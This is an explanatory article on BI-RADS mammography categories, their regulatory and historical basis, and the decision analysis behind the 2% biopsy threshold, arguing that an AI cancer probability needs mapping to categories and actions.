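# Why a malignancy probability alone is not an actionable output for mammography AI: BI-RADS categories and decision thresholds

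## What does a radiologist decide from a mammogram, and what do BI-RADS categories record?

Mammography is X-ray imaging of the breast, used to screen people without symptoms for breast cancer and to investigate lumps and other symptoms. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical imaging, reads the images and writes a report. In the United States and many other countries, these reports follow BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System of the American College of Radiology (ACR). BI-RADS includes a standard vocabulary for findings, numbered assessment categories and rules for auditing results. The college's overview, ACR's *BI-RADS*, gives the purpose as clear and consistent communication with the referring doctor, "with a final assessment and specific management recommendations".

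Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read mammograms return a number indicating the level of suspicion for cancer, such as "3% chance of cancer". The radiologist still has to choose an action: routine screening at the usual interval, more imaging now, repeat imaging in six months, or a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a tissue sample with a needle. The available actions change as the patient moves through care. At the screening examination, the radiologist decides whether to call the patient back for more imaging. After that imaging, the radiologist usually decides whether a biopsy is needed.

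### From screening to biopsy

A hypothetical 55-year-old woman without symptoms attends screening in the United States. A technologist takes two X-ray views of each breast, and the patient goes home. *The ACR BI-RADS Experience* (Burnside, Sickles and colleagues, 2009), a history of the system, explains that no doctor has to attend a screening examination because radiologists can read the images more efficiently in batches. The radiologist looks for abnormal features and compares the images with any earlier ones. If nothing needs attention, the radiologist records the assessment as "Negative" (category 1) or "Benign" (category 2), and the patient returns for routine screening.

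In this patient the radiologist sees a small mass in the left breast, but normal tissue hides part of its edge. The radiologist records "Incomplete: Need additional imaging evaluation", a form of category 0, and the clinic recalls the patient. So far the radiologist has decided only that the standard views are not enough to judge the mass.

At the diagnostic work-up, a radiologist is present or immediately available and tailors the examination to the finding. For this patient, that might mean an extra view that compresses the area around the mass, followed by ultrasound. The radiologist must then give a final assessment. ACR's *Mammography FAQ* (2024) advises against category 0 for diagnostic mammography, with few exceptions. For example, a radiologist who has finished mammography and ultrasound but would also like magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) should issue the final assessment first and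 list the MRI among the recommendations, so that the assessment remains valid if the patient never has the MRI. ACR also rules out MRI as a substitute for biopsy of a suspicious finding.

Suppose the extra views show an irregular mass with a blurred edge, and ultrasound shows that it is solid. The radiologist assigns category 4 and recommends a biopsy. The referring doctor receives the report, and the patient receives a summary in plain language. The patient decides whether to have the biopsy. If so, a pathologist examines the tissue and makes the diagnosis. If it is cancer, the patient plans treatment with a surgeon or an oncologist, and radiologists assign category 6 to images of the known cancer taken before definitive treatment.

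British screening involves more people in these decisions, as the Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on screening and symptomatic breast imaging* (2025) describes. Double reading of screening mammograms is mandatory. A recalled person has "triple assessment", which consists of further imaging, a clinical examination and, where appropriate, tissue sampling. One clinician, the "responsible assessor", is accountable for the whole assessment. A multidisciplinary team should discuss every case with tissue sampling. In cases without it, a second responsible assessor should review the case and confirm agreement before the person is finally discharged.

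### The categories and their ranges

The table below follows ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025), a four-page summary of the current mammography vocabulary and categories.

| Category | Meaning | Likelihood of malignancy | Usual management |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | None defined | Recall for more imaging, or comparison with earlier mammograms |
| 1 | Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
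| 2 | Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Above 0% to 2% | Short-interval (six-month) follow-up or continued surveillance |
| 4 | Suspicious | Above 2% to under 95% | Tissue diagnosis |
| 4A | Low suspicion | Above 2% to 10% | Tissue diagnosis |
| 4B | Moderate suspicion | Above 10% to 50% | Tissue diagnosis |
| 4C | High suspicion | Above 50% to under 95% | Tissue diagnosis |
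| 5 | Highly suggestive of malignancy | At least 95% | Tissue diagnosis |
| 6 | Known biopsy-proven malignancy | None defined | Follow-up with a surgeon or oncologist, and definitive local treatment (usually surgery) when appropriate |

BI-RADS categories 1 to 5 roughly follow rising risk of cancer, but categories 0 and 6 are not part of that scale. Category 0 means that the assessment is incomplete. Patients in it may have anything from a harmless overlap of normal tissue to a cancer that the standard views show poorly. Category 6 means that a pathologist has already confirmed cancer. A program that sorted patients by their chance of cancer could not assign either category, however accurate its estimates, because neither depends on that chance.

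Categories 1 and 2 carry the same likelihood of cancer and the same management, but differ in whether the radiologist describes a benign finding in the report. Biopsy becomes the usual recommendation between categories 3 and 4, at a 2% likelihood of cancer. This threshold grew out of studies in which doctors monitored probably benign findings instead of biopsying them. Above it, a patient would normally have a biopsy whether the finding had a 3% or a 90% chance of being cancer.

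The ACR added the optional subdivisions of category 4 (4A, 4B and 4C) in the fourth edition of BI-RADS, in 2003. According to Burnside and colleagues, the college meant them to help doctors and patients understand what the biopsy was likely to find and what would probably follow. A benign result is expected after a 4A assessment, but after 4C it is surprising and gives the radiologist reason to ask whether the needle missed the target. A practice can also check its own judgement by counting how many of its findings in each subdivision prove to be cancer.

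That check has supported the ranges reasonably well in breast MRI. *BI-RADS v2025*, a review of the current manual by Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026), collects results from MRI studies in which biopsies found cancer in 2.5% to 14.2% of 4A findings, 21.4% to 41.2% of 4B findings and 77.2% to 83.3% of 4C findings. The upper figure for 4A is above the official range, but the three groups remain in the expected order, with wide gaps between them.

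### From descriptors to a category

Radiologists choose a category using descriptors, the standard BI-RADS terms for the features of a finding. For a mass, the radiologist picks one term each for shape, margin and density. A margin is "circumscribed" if at least 75% of it is sharp, and "obscured" if neighbouring tissue hides 25% or more of it but the visible part is sharp. An "indistinct" margin has no clear boundary along all or part of its length, and a "spiculated" one has lines radiating from the mass.

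Radiology Assistant's *BI-RADS for Mammography and Ultrasound 2013*, a teaching resource, gives the usual meaning of these terms. Circumscribed margins typically indicate a benign mass, such as a cyst, although some cancers have them too. An obscured margin requires further imaging. An indistinct margin is suspicious because it may reflect growth into the surrounding tissue, and a spiculated margin is highly suggestive of cancer.

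At screening, the margin of the patient's mass was obscured, so the radiologist assigned category 0 and recalled the patient. At the work-up, the radiologist could describe an irregular mass of equal density with an indistinct margin. These findings support category 4, and the radiologist might specify 4B to record moderate suspicion. If the extra view had shown radiating lines, the radiologist would probably have chosen 4C or 5. If ultrasound had shown a simple cyst, the radiologist would have assigned category 2 and returned the patient to routine screening. All these outcomes were still possible when only the screening images were available.

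Calcifications are small deposits of calcium that show up as white specks. Radiologists use a specific set of terms to describe their form and distribution. "Grouped" generally means at least five specks within 1 cm of each other, or a larger number within 2 cm. "Amorphous" specks are too small or hazy for the radiologist to make out their shape. Burnside and colleagues cite a study in which about 20% of amorphous calcifications were malignant. That rate falls within the range of 4B, so the usual recommendation for a group of amorphous calcifications is biopsy. "Fine linear or fine linear-branching" specks raise more concern.

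An extra view can reverse that recommendation. Calcium sometimes settles as sediment at the bottom of tiny cysts, a benign condition that BI-RADS calls "layering". These deposits are often faint, round and smudgy when viewed from above, but they are sharper and often crescent-shaped from the side, because the radiologist sees the sediment edge-on. This change of shape is the most important sign of layering, and it allows the radiologist to assign a worrying group of specks to category 2.

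Radiologists have no formula for turning descriptors into a category. Minichetti and colleagues stress that the assessment of a mass depends not only on its shape but also on its margin, internal features, associated findings and clinical context. Change since the last examination matters too. The ACR gives two examples from work-ups that combine mammography and ultrasound. If mammography shows a suspicious abnormality and ultrasound shows nothing, the category is still 4. A small area of denser tissue can be category 3 if it has no associated mass, calcifications or distortion, if there is no matching finding on ultrasound or by touch, and if no earlier mammograms exist. Because these assessments require judgement, radiologists sometimes disagree on the category.

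### Why the system is "decision oriented"

In the 1980s, as more people had mammograms, practices varied widely in quality and radiation dose. The American Medical Association complained that many mammogram reports contained unintelligible descriptions and ambiguous recommendations, and that interpretation was often indecisive. A doctor who received such a report might not know whether the patient needed anything done. The ACR set up a committee to write reporting guidelines, with participating bodies including the National Cancer Institute and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The first edition of BI-RADS appeared in 1993.

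The committee recommended that mammography be "decision oriented". The radiologist would end each report with one category from a short list, each matched to a standard recommendation. According to the history by Burnside and colleagues, both evidence and practical need shaped the list. Category 3 rested on published evidence that follow-up was a safe alternative to biopsy for a clearly defined group of findings. The committee added category 5 at the request of the American College of Surgeons to identify "classic" cancers, so that women in areas without image-guided biopsy could go straight to an operation for a rapid tissue diagnosis and immediate surgery.

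The descriptors were also based on evidence. Researchers tested lists of predictive features with radiologists, including in one study with six readers and 150 cases, and found that generalists who used the lists carefully performed as well as mammography specialists. The committee later revised terms that did not work. For example, when data showed that "pleomorphic" calcifications were no more likely to be cancer than suspicious calcifications in general, it split the term into "coarse heterogeneous" and "fine pleomorphic". Later research found that the new terms separated higher from lower risk.

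In a 1994 editorial, a critic objected that the main problem was a lack of expertise, which standard words would not supply. The vocabulary's developers replied that without standard terms no one could collect the data needed to improve. Their reply is persuasive about data collection, since an auditor can count categories but mostly cannot count free-text impressions. It does not answer the critic's main point, because a radiologist who misjudges a mass will choose the wrong category even with full command of the standard terms.

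US federal regulations now require a written report of every mammographic examination, with an overall final assessment in prescribed words (21 CFR 900.12(c), eCFR). These range from "Negative" to "Known Biopsy-Proven Malignancy", with a separate phrase for mammograms that check the position of a tissue marker. If the physician cannot give a final assessment because the work-up is incomplete, the report must carry one of two "Incomplete" statements and the reason. The report must also recommend any further action to the healthcare provider. If the assessment is "Suspicious" or "Highly Suggestive of Malignancy", the facility must inform both patient and provider within seven calendar days of the final interpretation.

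Under this rule, a facility could not issue a report whose only conclusion was "3% chance of cancer" or "4A". The ACR explains that the FDA requires the category in words, that the numeric code is optional, and that a subdivision can accompany "Suspicious" but cannot replace it. The regulation describes a "Suspicious" finding as one with "a definite probability of being malignant" but sets no percentages. The ranges in the table come from the ACR.

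### Category and recommendation after 2013

The fixed pairing of category and action caused trouble in category 3 when a radiologist judged a finding probably benign but still thought biopsy was right for the patient. In AuntMinnie's radiology news report *New BI-RADS uncouples assessment and management* (2014), Ulrich Bick, a radiologist at the Charité hospital in Berlin, explains that under the old rules the radiologist had to consider raising the category to 4 to justify the biopsy. Under the fifth edition, dated 2013, the radiologist can keep category 3 and recommend biopsy based on additional information. The ACR announced the change in its *BIRADS Atlas Preface*, with a solitary group of punctate (very small, round) calcifications as the example.

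A patient's circumstances can justify such a biopsy. Someone who cannot return in six months, or who is about to start treatment for another disease, may reasonably prefer an answer now. These circumstances don't make the finding more likely to be cancer, so raising it to category 4 would record a false estimate and distort any later count of how many category 4 findings prove malignant. Since 2013, radiologists have been able to use the category to record their assessment of the images and the recommendation to record what to do for this patient. The two usually agree, but the report needs both when they differ.

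### What the 2025 manual changed

The ACR released the current version of BI-RADS, v2025, on 1 December 2025. It keeps the categories and their link to management, but several changes affect how radiologists use them.

Category 0 now has two forms, one for more imaging and one for earlier mammograms. Dana Smetherman, the college's chief executive, explained the change in Radiology Business' *ACR outlines key changes in the new BI-RADS guidelines* (2025). The old wording mentioned additional imaging even when the radiologist only wanted old images from another clinic, so patients or their doctors could conclude that the patient had to come back. The federal rule already made the same distinction. After a facility reports "Need prior mammograms for comparison", it has 30 calendar days to issue a follow-up report, whether or not it obtains the old images. FDA's *MQSA Alternative Standard 25*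 (2024) allows that follow-up report to be "Need additional imaging evaluation", so a patient can move from one form of category 0 to the other before getting a final assessment.

Under the manual, radiologists should also not use category 0 for a finding that is already suspicious. Minichetti and colleagues report that such a finding should get category 4 or 5 without delay, so wanting one more image is not a reason to postpone the recommendation.

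The manual has an updated table showing what share of calcifications of each suspicious form prove malignant. Fine pleomorphic and fine linear or branching calcifications carry a substantially higher risk than amorphous or coarse heterogeneous ones. The college removed the table for distribution. Radiologists still describe distribution, and it may influence a particular case, but the assessment now depends mostly on form. The difference in risk between forms rarely changes the action because, as Bick pointed out about the previous edition, every suspicious form has a risk above 2% and so needs a biopsy.

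The recommended action did change for one finding, the solitary dilated milk duct. Earlier editions generally put it in category 4A, which means biopsy. Newer studies found a low likelihood of cancer when the patient has no symptoms and the images show no other suspicious feature, so radiologists may now call such a duct benign, category 2. The duct looks the same on the image as before, but better outcome data lowered the estimated probability of cancer.

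The fourth change adds outcomes for initial category 3 assessments to the basic audit, according to a comparison of the two editions by ACR (2025). A practice that tracks these outcomes can check whether no more than 2% of its category 3 patients have cancer. If the rate is higher, its radiologists are telling some patients to wait who should have had a biopsy.

### A British scale for comparison

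British radiologists use a five-point scale, with the prefix M for mammography. An appendix to the draft of the RCR's *Guidance on screening and symptomatic breast imaging* defines the categories in words, without percentages. Category 3, "indeterminate/probably benign", overlaps in name with BI-RADS category 3 but leads to a different action. The guidance calls for further investigation, and for biopsy if the finding remains uncertain.

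Two British studies of patients with symptoms measured the cancer risk in each category of the UK five-point system. *Quantification of breast cancer risk based on the UK five-point classification system* (Tzias, George and colleagues, 2011) reports the number of cancers among 3,149 mammograms at a London hospital. *Quantification of the UK five-point breast imaging classification and mapping to BI-RADS* (Taylor, Britton and colleagues, 2011) uses 15,288 mammograms and 10,642 ultrasound examinations from Cambridge to match each British category with the BI-RADS category of similar risk.

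| UK category | Meaning | Share with cancer (Tzias and colleagues) | Closest BI-RADS category (Taylor and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 0.3% | 1 |
| 2 | Benign | 0.6% | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | Indeterminate or probably benign | 13.5% | 4A or 4B |
| 4 | Suspicious | 63.6% | 4C |
| 5 | Highly suspicious | 83.0% | 5 |

The results agree that a British 3 corresponds to a BI-RADS 4. They agree less well at the top of the scale, where 83% is below the 95% expected for BI-RADS 5, but this gap may be chance because the London figures include only 78 cancers across all five categories. An AI developer who trained a system on British 3s and presented its output as BI-RADS 3 would be telling radiologists to wait six months over such findings, even though more than one in ten were cancer in the London series.

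### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Studies of radiologists and AI systems describe accuracy with the same few measures, all of which depend on a definition of a positive result and a follow-up period for finding cancer. Under the v2025 manual, a screening examination is positive if the radiologist obtains images beyond the standard set to evaluate a finding. According to the ACR, the screening examination stays in category 0 for the audit, whatever the work-up later shows.

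The following counts are invented for illustration. Radiologists screen 10,000 people, of whom 60 prove to have cancer within a year.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Not recalled | 10 | 8,990 | 9,000 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with cancer who have a positive result, here 50 of 60, or 83%. Specificity is the share of people without cancer who have a negative result, here 8,990 of 9,940, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of people with a positive result who have cancer, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%.

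Positive predictive value depends heavily on what counts as positive. Suppose that after the work-up radiologists recommend biopsy for 200 of the 1,000 recalled people, including all 50 with cancer. The positive predictive value of a biopsy recommendation is 50 of 200, or 25%. If only 180 of them have the biopsy, again including all 50 with cancer, the value for biopsies performed is 28%. American audits label the values for recalls, biopsy recommendations and biopsies performed PPV1, PPV2 and PPV3, respectively.

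Positive predictive value also depends on how common cancer is. If 30 of the 10,000 people had cancer instead of 60, radiologists with the same sensitivity and specificity would recall 25 people with cancer and about 953 without. The positive predictive value of recall would fall from 5% to about 2.6%.

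## Why is biopsy recommended above a 2% chance of cancer?

The follow-up studies behind the 2% limit looked at only a few kinds of finding. Radiologists later began applying it to every kind, according to *What Is the Optimal Threshold at Which to Recommend Breast Biopsy?* (Burnside, Chhatwal and Alagoz, 2012). At that stage, no decision analysis supported the number. The limit matters to many people because, by the same paper's estimate, doctors in the United States perform just over 700,000 breast biopsies a year, and about three quarters of them show no cancer.

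### The follow-up studies

In the largest of the early studies, published in 1991, the radiologist Edward Sickles followed 3,184 consecutive findings that looked probably benign on mammography and could not be felt. Patients were to have four mammograms over three to three and a half years, and Sickles traced the outcome of every case, including patients who did not keep to the plan. Seventeen findings (0.5%) proved to be cancer. In 15 of the 17, a change on the mammogram revealed the cancer before anyone could feel a lump. All 17 cancers were stage 0 or 1, the earliest stages, and none of the 17 women had any sign of tumour when the study was published.

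If the true risk had been 2%, Sickles would have found about 64 cancers. The observed rate was therefore well below the 2% limit that radiologists later based on this result. The stage of the cancers matters as much as their number, because even a low risk would not justify waiting if the delay made the few patients with cancer lose their chance of a cure.

Waiting also depends on patients coming back. In *Mammographic follow-up of low-suspicion lesions* (1991), 144 of 2,650 patients' mammograms showed minor abnormalities that led to a recommendation for follow-up. Of those patients, 88% had complied at four months, 71% at one year and 47% at three years. Ten patients had a finding that progressed, and one of them had cancer. The researchers called follow-up a reasonable alternative to surgical biopsy, but doctors now usually take the sample with a needle. Needle biopsy is easier on the patient,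 which is a reason to accept it at a lower risk of cancer, yet the threshold stayed at 2%.

These studies covered specific findings. *Impact of Imaging Biomarkers and AI on Breast Cancer Management*, a review, lists the mammographic findings that properly belong in category 3: a solitary circumscribed mass, a focal asymmetry with no match on ultrasound, and a group of punctate calcifications. The original definition also assumed that the radiologist had no earlier images to show whether the finding was stable. *Assessment and Management of Challenging BI-RADS Category 3 Mammographic Lesions* (2018) explains that radiologists now use the category for many findings that do have earlier images, and that the fifth edition of BI-RADS allows them discretion.

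So the follow-up evidence supports waiting when the risk is around 0.5% and the finding is of a familiar benign-looking type. Sickles did not compare follow-up with biopsy in patients at 2% risk, or study whether waiting did harm when the risk was 3% or 4%. Deciding where biopsy becomes worthwhile requires comparing its benefits and harms directly.

### What a 2% threshold implies

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer devised a formula for such comparisons. They designed it for treatment decisions, but it works the same way for biopsy. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the formula's parts.

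Let p be the probability that the finding is cancer. Let B be the benefit of biopsy to a person who has cancer, meaning how much better off that person is with a biopsy now than without one. Let H be the harm to a person who does not have cancer, which includes pain, anxiety, lost time and the risk of complications. B and H must be in the same unit, such as weeks of healthy life. On average, a biopsy then gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × H. It does more good than harm when

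p × B > (1 − p) × H, or, rearranged, p > H / (H + B).

The fraction on the right is the action threshold. Setting it to 2%, or 1/50, gives H + B = 50H, so B = 49H. Among 50 people who each have a 2% risk, on average one has cancer and 49 do not. Biopsying all 50 breaks even if the benefit to the one with cancer equals the total harm to the other 49. A threshold of 1% would mean that the benefit is 99 times the harm, compared with 19 times at 5% and 9 times at 10%.

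Recommending biopsy above a 2% chance of cancer implies that a biopsy helps a person with cancer about 49 times as much as it harms a person without it. The formula can also be used to test proposals for a different threshold. Anyone who proposes 10% has to explain why the benefit is only nine times the harm.

B depends on what follow-up the patient would have without the biopsy, since the finding would rarely be ignored for good. If the next mammogram would be in six months, B is the value of finding the cancer six months sooner, and B is probably larger if the next mammogram is a year away. The same finding can therefore have different biopsy thresholds in two clinics with different follow-up.

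Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula double-counts when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent, as with a repeat blood clot. They say the formula does apply to cancer, for example, because a pathologist makes the diagnosis and the benefits of treatment are measured by later illness and survival. They add a weight for the patient's values. For a patient who minds the harms of biopsy twice as much as average, a 2% threshold would rise to 2/51, or 3.9%.

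### Three actions need two thresholds

After a work-up, a radiologist usually has three options: routine screening, short-interval follow-up or biopsy. Pauker and Kassirer analyzed a similar choice in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), in which a doctor can withhold treatment, treat at once, or test first and treat according to the result. They derived two threshold probabilities. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and test first between them.

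The same reasoning works for breast findings. The numbers below are invented, and count days of healthy life relative to routine screening.

| Action now | Loss to a person without cancer | Gain to a person with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 0 | 0 |
| Short-interval follow-up | 1 day | 99 days |
| Biopsy | 5 days | 295 days |

Follow-up becomes better than routine screening when the chance of cancer reaches 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. With biopsy instead of follow-up, a person without cancer loses another 4 days and a person with cancer gains another 196, so biopsy becomes the best choice at 4/(4 + 196), or 2%. Having follow-up as a low-harm middle option raises the threshold for biopsy. If the clinic could not offer it, biopsy would become better than routine screening at 5/300, or about 1.7%.

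It is also possible that six-month follow-up is never the best option. Suppose a patient would dread the wait so much that the harm of follow-up was equivalent to 3 days instead of 1. Follow-up would then be better than routine screening only above a 2.9% chance of cancer, where biopsy would already be better than both. The sensible choice for that patient would be routine screening below 1.7% and biopsy above it.

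BI-RADS gives a usable number for only one of these two thresholds. The upper limit of category 3 is 2%, but its lower limit is "above 0%", which is little help to a radiologist deciding whether a benign-looking finding justifies an extra visit.

Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, points out that the 1980 method treats a test as having a fixed sensitivity and specificity, as though the result were simply positive or negative. Many tests give a graded result, and the best cut-off for reading it depends on the probability of disease before the test. Mungan shows that ignoring this leads to too little testing. A follow-up mammogram gives a graded result, because a finding can change a little or a lot, so follow-up may be worthwhile over a wider range of probabilities than the 1980 method suggests.

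### The 2012 decision model

Using the formula for real patients requires values for B and H, which Burnside, Chhatwal and Alagoz estimated with a Markov decision process. This is a mathematical method for finding the best series of choices when each choice affects an uncertain future. The researchers measured outcomes in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in full health as one and a year in worse health as less.

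In the model, a radiologist makes one decision a year for each patient. The patient is in one of 104 states. Of these, 101 are risk scores in whole percentages from 0% to 100%, and the other three are a benign biopsy, a malignant biopsy and death. A separate statistical model calculates the risk from the patient's characteristics and the BI-RADS descriptors. For example, a 55-year-old with coarse heterogeneous calcifications had a calculated risk of 12.2%, so she entered the model with a risk score of 12%.

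The radiologist can choose biopsy or another mammogram in a year. If the patient waits, she may die during the year, and that risk rises with her probability of having an untreated cancer. If she survives, she gets a new risk score. The researchers estimated how scores change from year to year using patients who had several mammograms, and they filled in missing years by linear interpolation. For example, if a patient scored 1% at age 40 and 5% at age 42, they assigned her 3% at age 41.

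If the patient has a biopsy at a risk of 5%, she has a 5% chance of a malignant result. After a malignant result, the model assigns her the average remaining life of a treated patient, taken from US cancer statistics, and includes no further decisions. After a benign result, she returns to yearly mammography, and the model subtracts a penalty for the biopsy that rises steadily from two weeks of life at age 40 to four weeks at age 100. The researchers started at the oldest age and worked backwards, finding the better action at each risk score and using the resulting values to find the better action a year earlier.

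The risk scores and yearly changes came from 48,744 mammography examinations of 18,270 patients in Wisconsin, with 477 cancers. The optimal threshold for biopsy was 2% from age 42 to 75. It was 1% below age 42 and between 3% and 5% above age 75.

Burnside and colleagues conclude that the model validates the 2% threshold. Given their assumptions it does, but the result depends heavily on the two-week penalty. By the simple formula, a two-week penalty and a 2% threshold imply a benefit of 98 weeks, or nearly two years of life, for each cancer biopsied now. With the same benefit, a three-week penalty, the highest the researchers tested at age 40, would raise the threshold to about 3%. With no penalty, the lowest value they tested, any risk of cancer would justify a biopsy. The risk scores are also whole percentages, so the model cannot locate the threshold more precisely than one percentage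 point, which is half the threshold itself.

Other researchers have put the harm of a biopsy much lower. *Cost-effectiveness of contrast-enhanced breast MRI in suspicious mammographic microcalcifications*, published in 2025, uses a quality-of-life loss of 0.05 for an unnecessary biopsy in a model that moves in monthly steps. If the loss lasts one month, it comes to about a day and a half. With the same benefit of 98 weeks, the threshold would be roughly 0.2%, and most of category 3 would qualify for biopsy. Nobody has firmly measured the harm of a benign biopsy, and the threshold changes almost in proportion to that harm.

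The finding about age is more robust. The threshold rose with age even when the researchers gave biopsy the same penalty at every age, because older patients have fewer years to gain from an early diagnosis.

The model's main omissions all make the threshold look lower than it should be. It leaves out short-interval follow-up, a middle option that would raise the threshold for biopsy. It also leaves out the quality of life lost to cancer and its treatment, so it overstates what patients gain from a diagnosis, particularly in old age. Finally, it assumes that biopsy never misses a cancer, though this has little effect. Reducing the benefit to match the 95.7% biopsy sensitivity used in the 2025 model of breast MRI would only raise the threshold from 2% to 2.1%.

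### Versions with short-interval follow-up

The same researchers built several related models. *Operational research techniques applied throughout cancer care services*, a review, describes the version that Chhatwal, Alagoz and Burnside published in 2010. It also compared biopsy with annual mammography, but calculated each patient's risk with a Bayesian network, a different kind of statistical model. The threshold again depended on age. This is some evidence that the age effect does not come from one way of estimating risk, but it is not independent confirmation, because the team and the structure of the model were the same.

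Adding short-interval follow-up as an option gives two thresholds, as the simple calculation suggests. In preliminary results from *Biopsy or Short Interval Follow-Up?*, a 42-year-old should have follow-up above a 1% risk and biopsy above 2%. For an 82-year-old, the thresholds are 2% and 4%. The average risk in Sickles's series was 0.5%, so under this model many patients with typical category 3 findings would return to annual screening.

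The full version supports the same conclusion. *Optimal policies for reducing unnecessary follow up mammography* (2013) reports that radiologists find cancer after fewer than 1% of their recommendations for short-interval follow-up, and gives conditions under which the best policy has exactly two cut-offs. According to the review, the model's policy included fewer biopsies and follow-up mammograms than the radiologists in the data had recommended. *The Effect of Budgetary Restrictions on Breast Cancer Diagnostic Decisions* adds a spending limit to the same kind of model. Its optimal thresholds cost about 22% less than actual practice, with no loss of QALYs, and follow-up mammograms were the first thing to cut when the budget was tight.

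These results give more reason to change the lower limit of category 3 than the upper one. Radiologists who applied them would biopsy middle-aged patients at about the same risk as now, and would recommend short-interval follow-up for fewer findings.

### What happens if the cut-off is higher?

Flowers, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2013), in *Reducing false-positive biopsies*, tested higher cut-offs on 124 findings in categories 4 and 5 at a breast clinic in San Francisco. A radiologist with 29 years of experience, who did not know the outcomes, estimated each finding's percentage risk of invasive cancer and, separately, of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk duct. The researchers then calculated what would have happened if only findings above certain risks had gone to biopsy and the rest to six-month follow-up. There were 35 cancers, 23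 of them invasive and 12 DCIS alone.

| Biopsy if the estimated risk is at least | Biopsies avoided | Share of biopsies finding cancer | Invasive cancers delayed | DCIS delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule (all 124 findings) | 0 | 28% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% for DCIS or 10% for invasive cancer | 27 (22%) | 36% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% for DCIS or 10% for invasive cancer | 60 (48%) | 47% | 1 | 4 |
| 10% for invasive cancer, whatever the DCIS risk | 70 (56%) | 46% | 2 | 8 |

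The 10% cut-off for either kind of cancer avoids 27 biopsies and delays no cancer diagnoses, but 27 patients are too few to show that such findings fall below the 2% limit. Finding no cancers among 27 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

The higher cut-offs would have avoided more benign biopsies but delayed the diagnosis of some cancers. The paper gives the chance of missing an invasive cancer as 1% and 2%, but these are shares of all 124 findings. As shares of the 23 invasive cancers, they are 4% and 9%. Counting DCIS as well, the 50% cut-off for DCIS would have delayed the diagnosis of 5 of the 35 cancers and avoided 55 benign biopsies, or 11 for each delayed cancer. Ignoring DCIS risk altogether would have avoided 6 benign biopsies for each delayed cancer. Someone who accepts 49 benign biopsies for each cancer found should reject both options.

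Flowers and colleagues argue, in effect, that the ratio is wrong for these cancers. The two invasive tumours measured 3 mm and 2.5 mm, and would probably still have been at stage 1 six months later. DCIS is not an emergency, and much low-grade DCIS may never become invasive. The argument is plausible for most of the delayed cases, but two of the eight DCIS lesions were high grade, and high-grade DCIS can become invasive within a few years. The study also didn't change anyone's care. Doctors took tissue from 115 of the 124 findings, so the study assumes, rather than shows, that a six-month visit would have caught the delayed cancers in time. A single expert made all the estimates.

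In *Clinical Outcome of Breast Cancer BI-RADS 4 Lesions During 2003-2008*, a Thai study of 392 category 4 findings, none of the patients whom doctors assigned to close follow-up rather than immediate biopsy proved to have cancer. Doctors presumably chose the least worrying cases for follow-up, so the result supports their selection more than it supports a higher biopsy threshold for everyone.

The case for changing the threshold has grown stronger as the number of low-risk biopsies has risen. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review from late 2025, cites a hospital where 1,083 of 2,433 biopsied findings were category 4A, and about 8.8% of the 4A findings were cancer. That is roughly ten benign biopsies for each cancer, compared with 49 at the 2% threshold, so biopsy of the group as a whole is easy to justify by that standard. Any reduction in biopsies would have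 to come from findings near the bottom of the 4A range, which the 4A label does not identify.

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested a simpler rule, under which radiologists would biopsy findings rated 4B or higher and monitor those rated 4A. *Combined morphology and distribution features for risk stratification* (2026) examines calcifications with available pathology results. Moving the cut-off from 4A to 4B raised specificity from 48.0% to 81.1% but lowered sensitivity from 96.3% to 89.0%. The researchers call for prospective studies before anyone relies on these figures, because the data came from patients selected for biopsy.

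In an ultrasound study of 148 lesions that did not form a distinct mass, the same rule, a 4B cut-off, would have missed 36 of 77 cancers (*Impact of contrast-enhanced ultrasound optimized breast imaging reporting and data system category*, 2026). After the researchers revised the categories using contrast-enhanced ultrasound, which shows blood flow, it would have missed 5. In *Rethinking Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) 4* (2025), 25 of 136 category 4A findings (18.4%) were cancer, well above the official ceiling of 10%. If a radiologist at that hospital had stopped recommending biopsy for 4A, nearly one in five of the patients left waiting would have had cancer.

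Moving selected 4A nodules to category 3 looks more promising than moving the whole group. *Exploring the clinical value of quantitative ultrasound scoring method* (2026) describes a scoring system that moved 67 of 97 nodules in category 4A to category 3. One of the 67 (1.5%) was cancer. That is below the 2% threshold, but a second cancer would have put the group above it.

### One limit or a personal threshold?

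Those who want a higher threshold often point to overdiagnosis, the diagnosis of cancers that would never have caused symptoms or death. A patient with such a cancer gains nothing from a biopsy and may go through unnecessary surgery. *A new perspective on breast cancer diagnostic guidelines to reduce overdiagnosis* (2022) cites estimates that 10% to 40% of breast cancer diagnoses are overdiagnoses. Its decision model uses different thresholds for different types of cancer and reduced overdiagnosis by 20% in a simulation of the US screening population.

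The simple formula can be used to estimate how much overdiagnosis would raise the threshold. If finding 40% of the cancers detected by biopsy brought no benefit, the average benefit would fall from 98 weeks to about 59, and the threshold would rise from 2% to 3.3%. Counting the harm of needless treatment would raise it further. But the threshold would reach 10% only if the average benefit fell to 18 weeks, and overdiagnosis alone is unlikely to reduce it that much. Flowers and colleagues make the stronger argument that radiologists can often tell which findings would be DCIS and could apply a higher threshold to those alone.

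Age and illness support a personal threshold more directly. A person of 82, or a younger one with severe heart failure, has fewer years to gain from finding a small cancer early. Preferences also differ. Some patients would accept a 4% risk of cancer to avoid a needle, while others would want a biopsy at 1% because they could not bear to wait. Burnside and colleagues suggest tailoring the threshold to each patient's risk tolerance and view of the harm.

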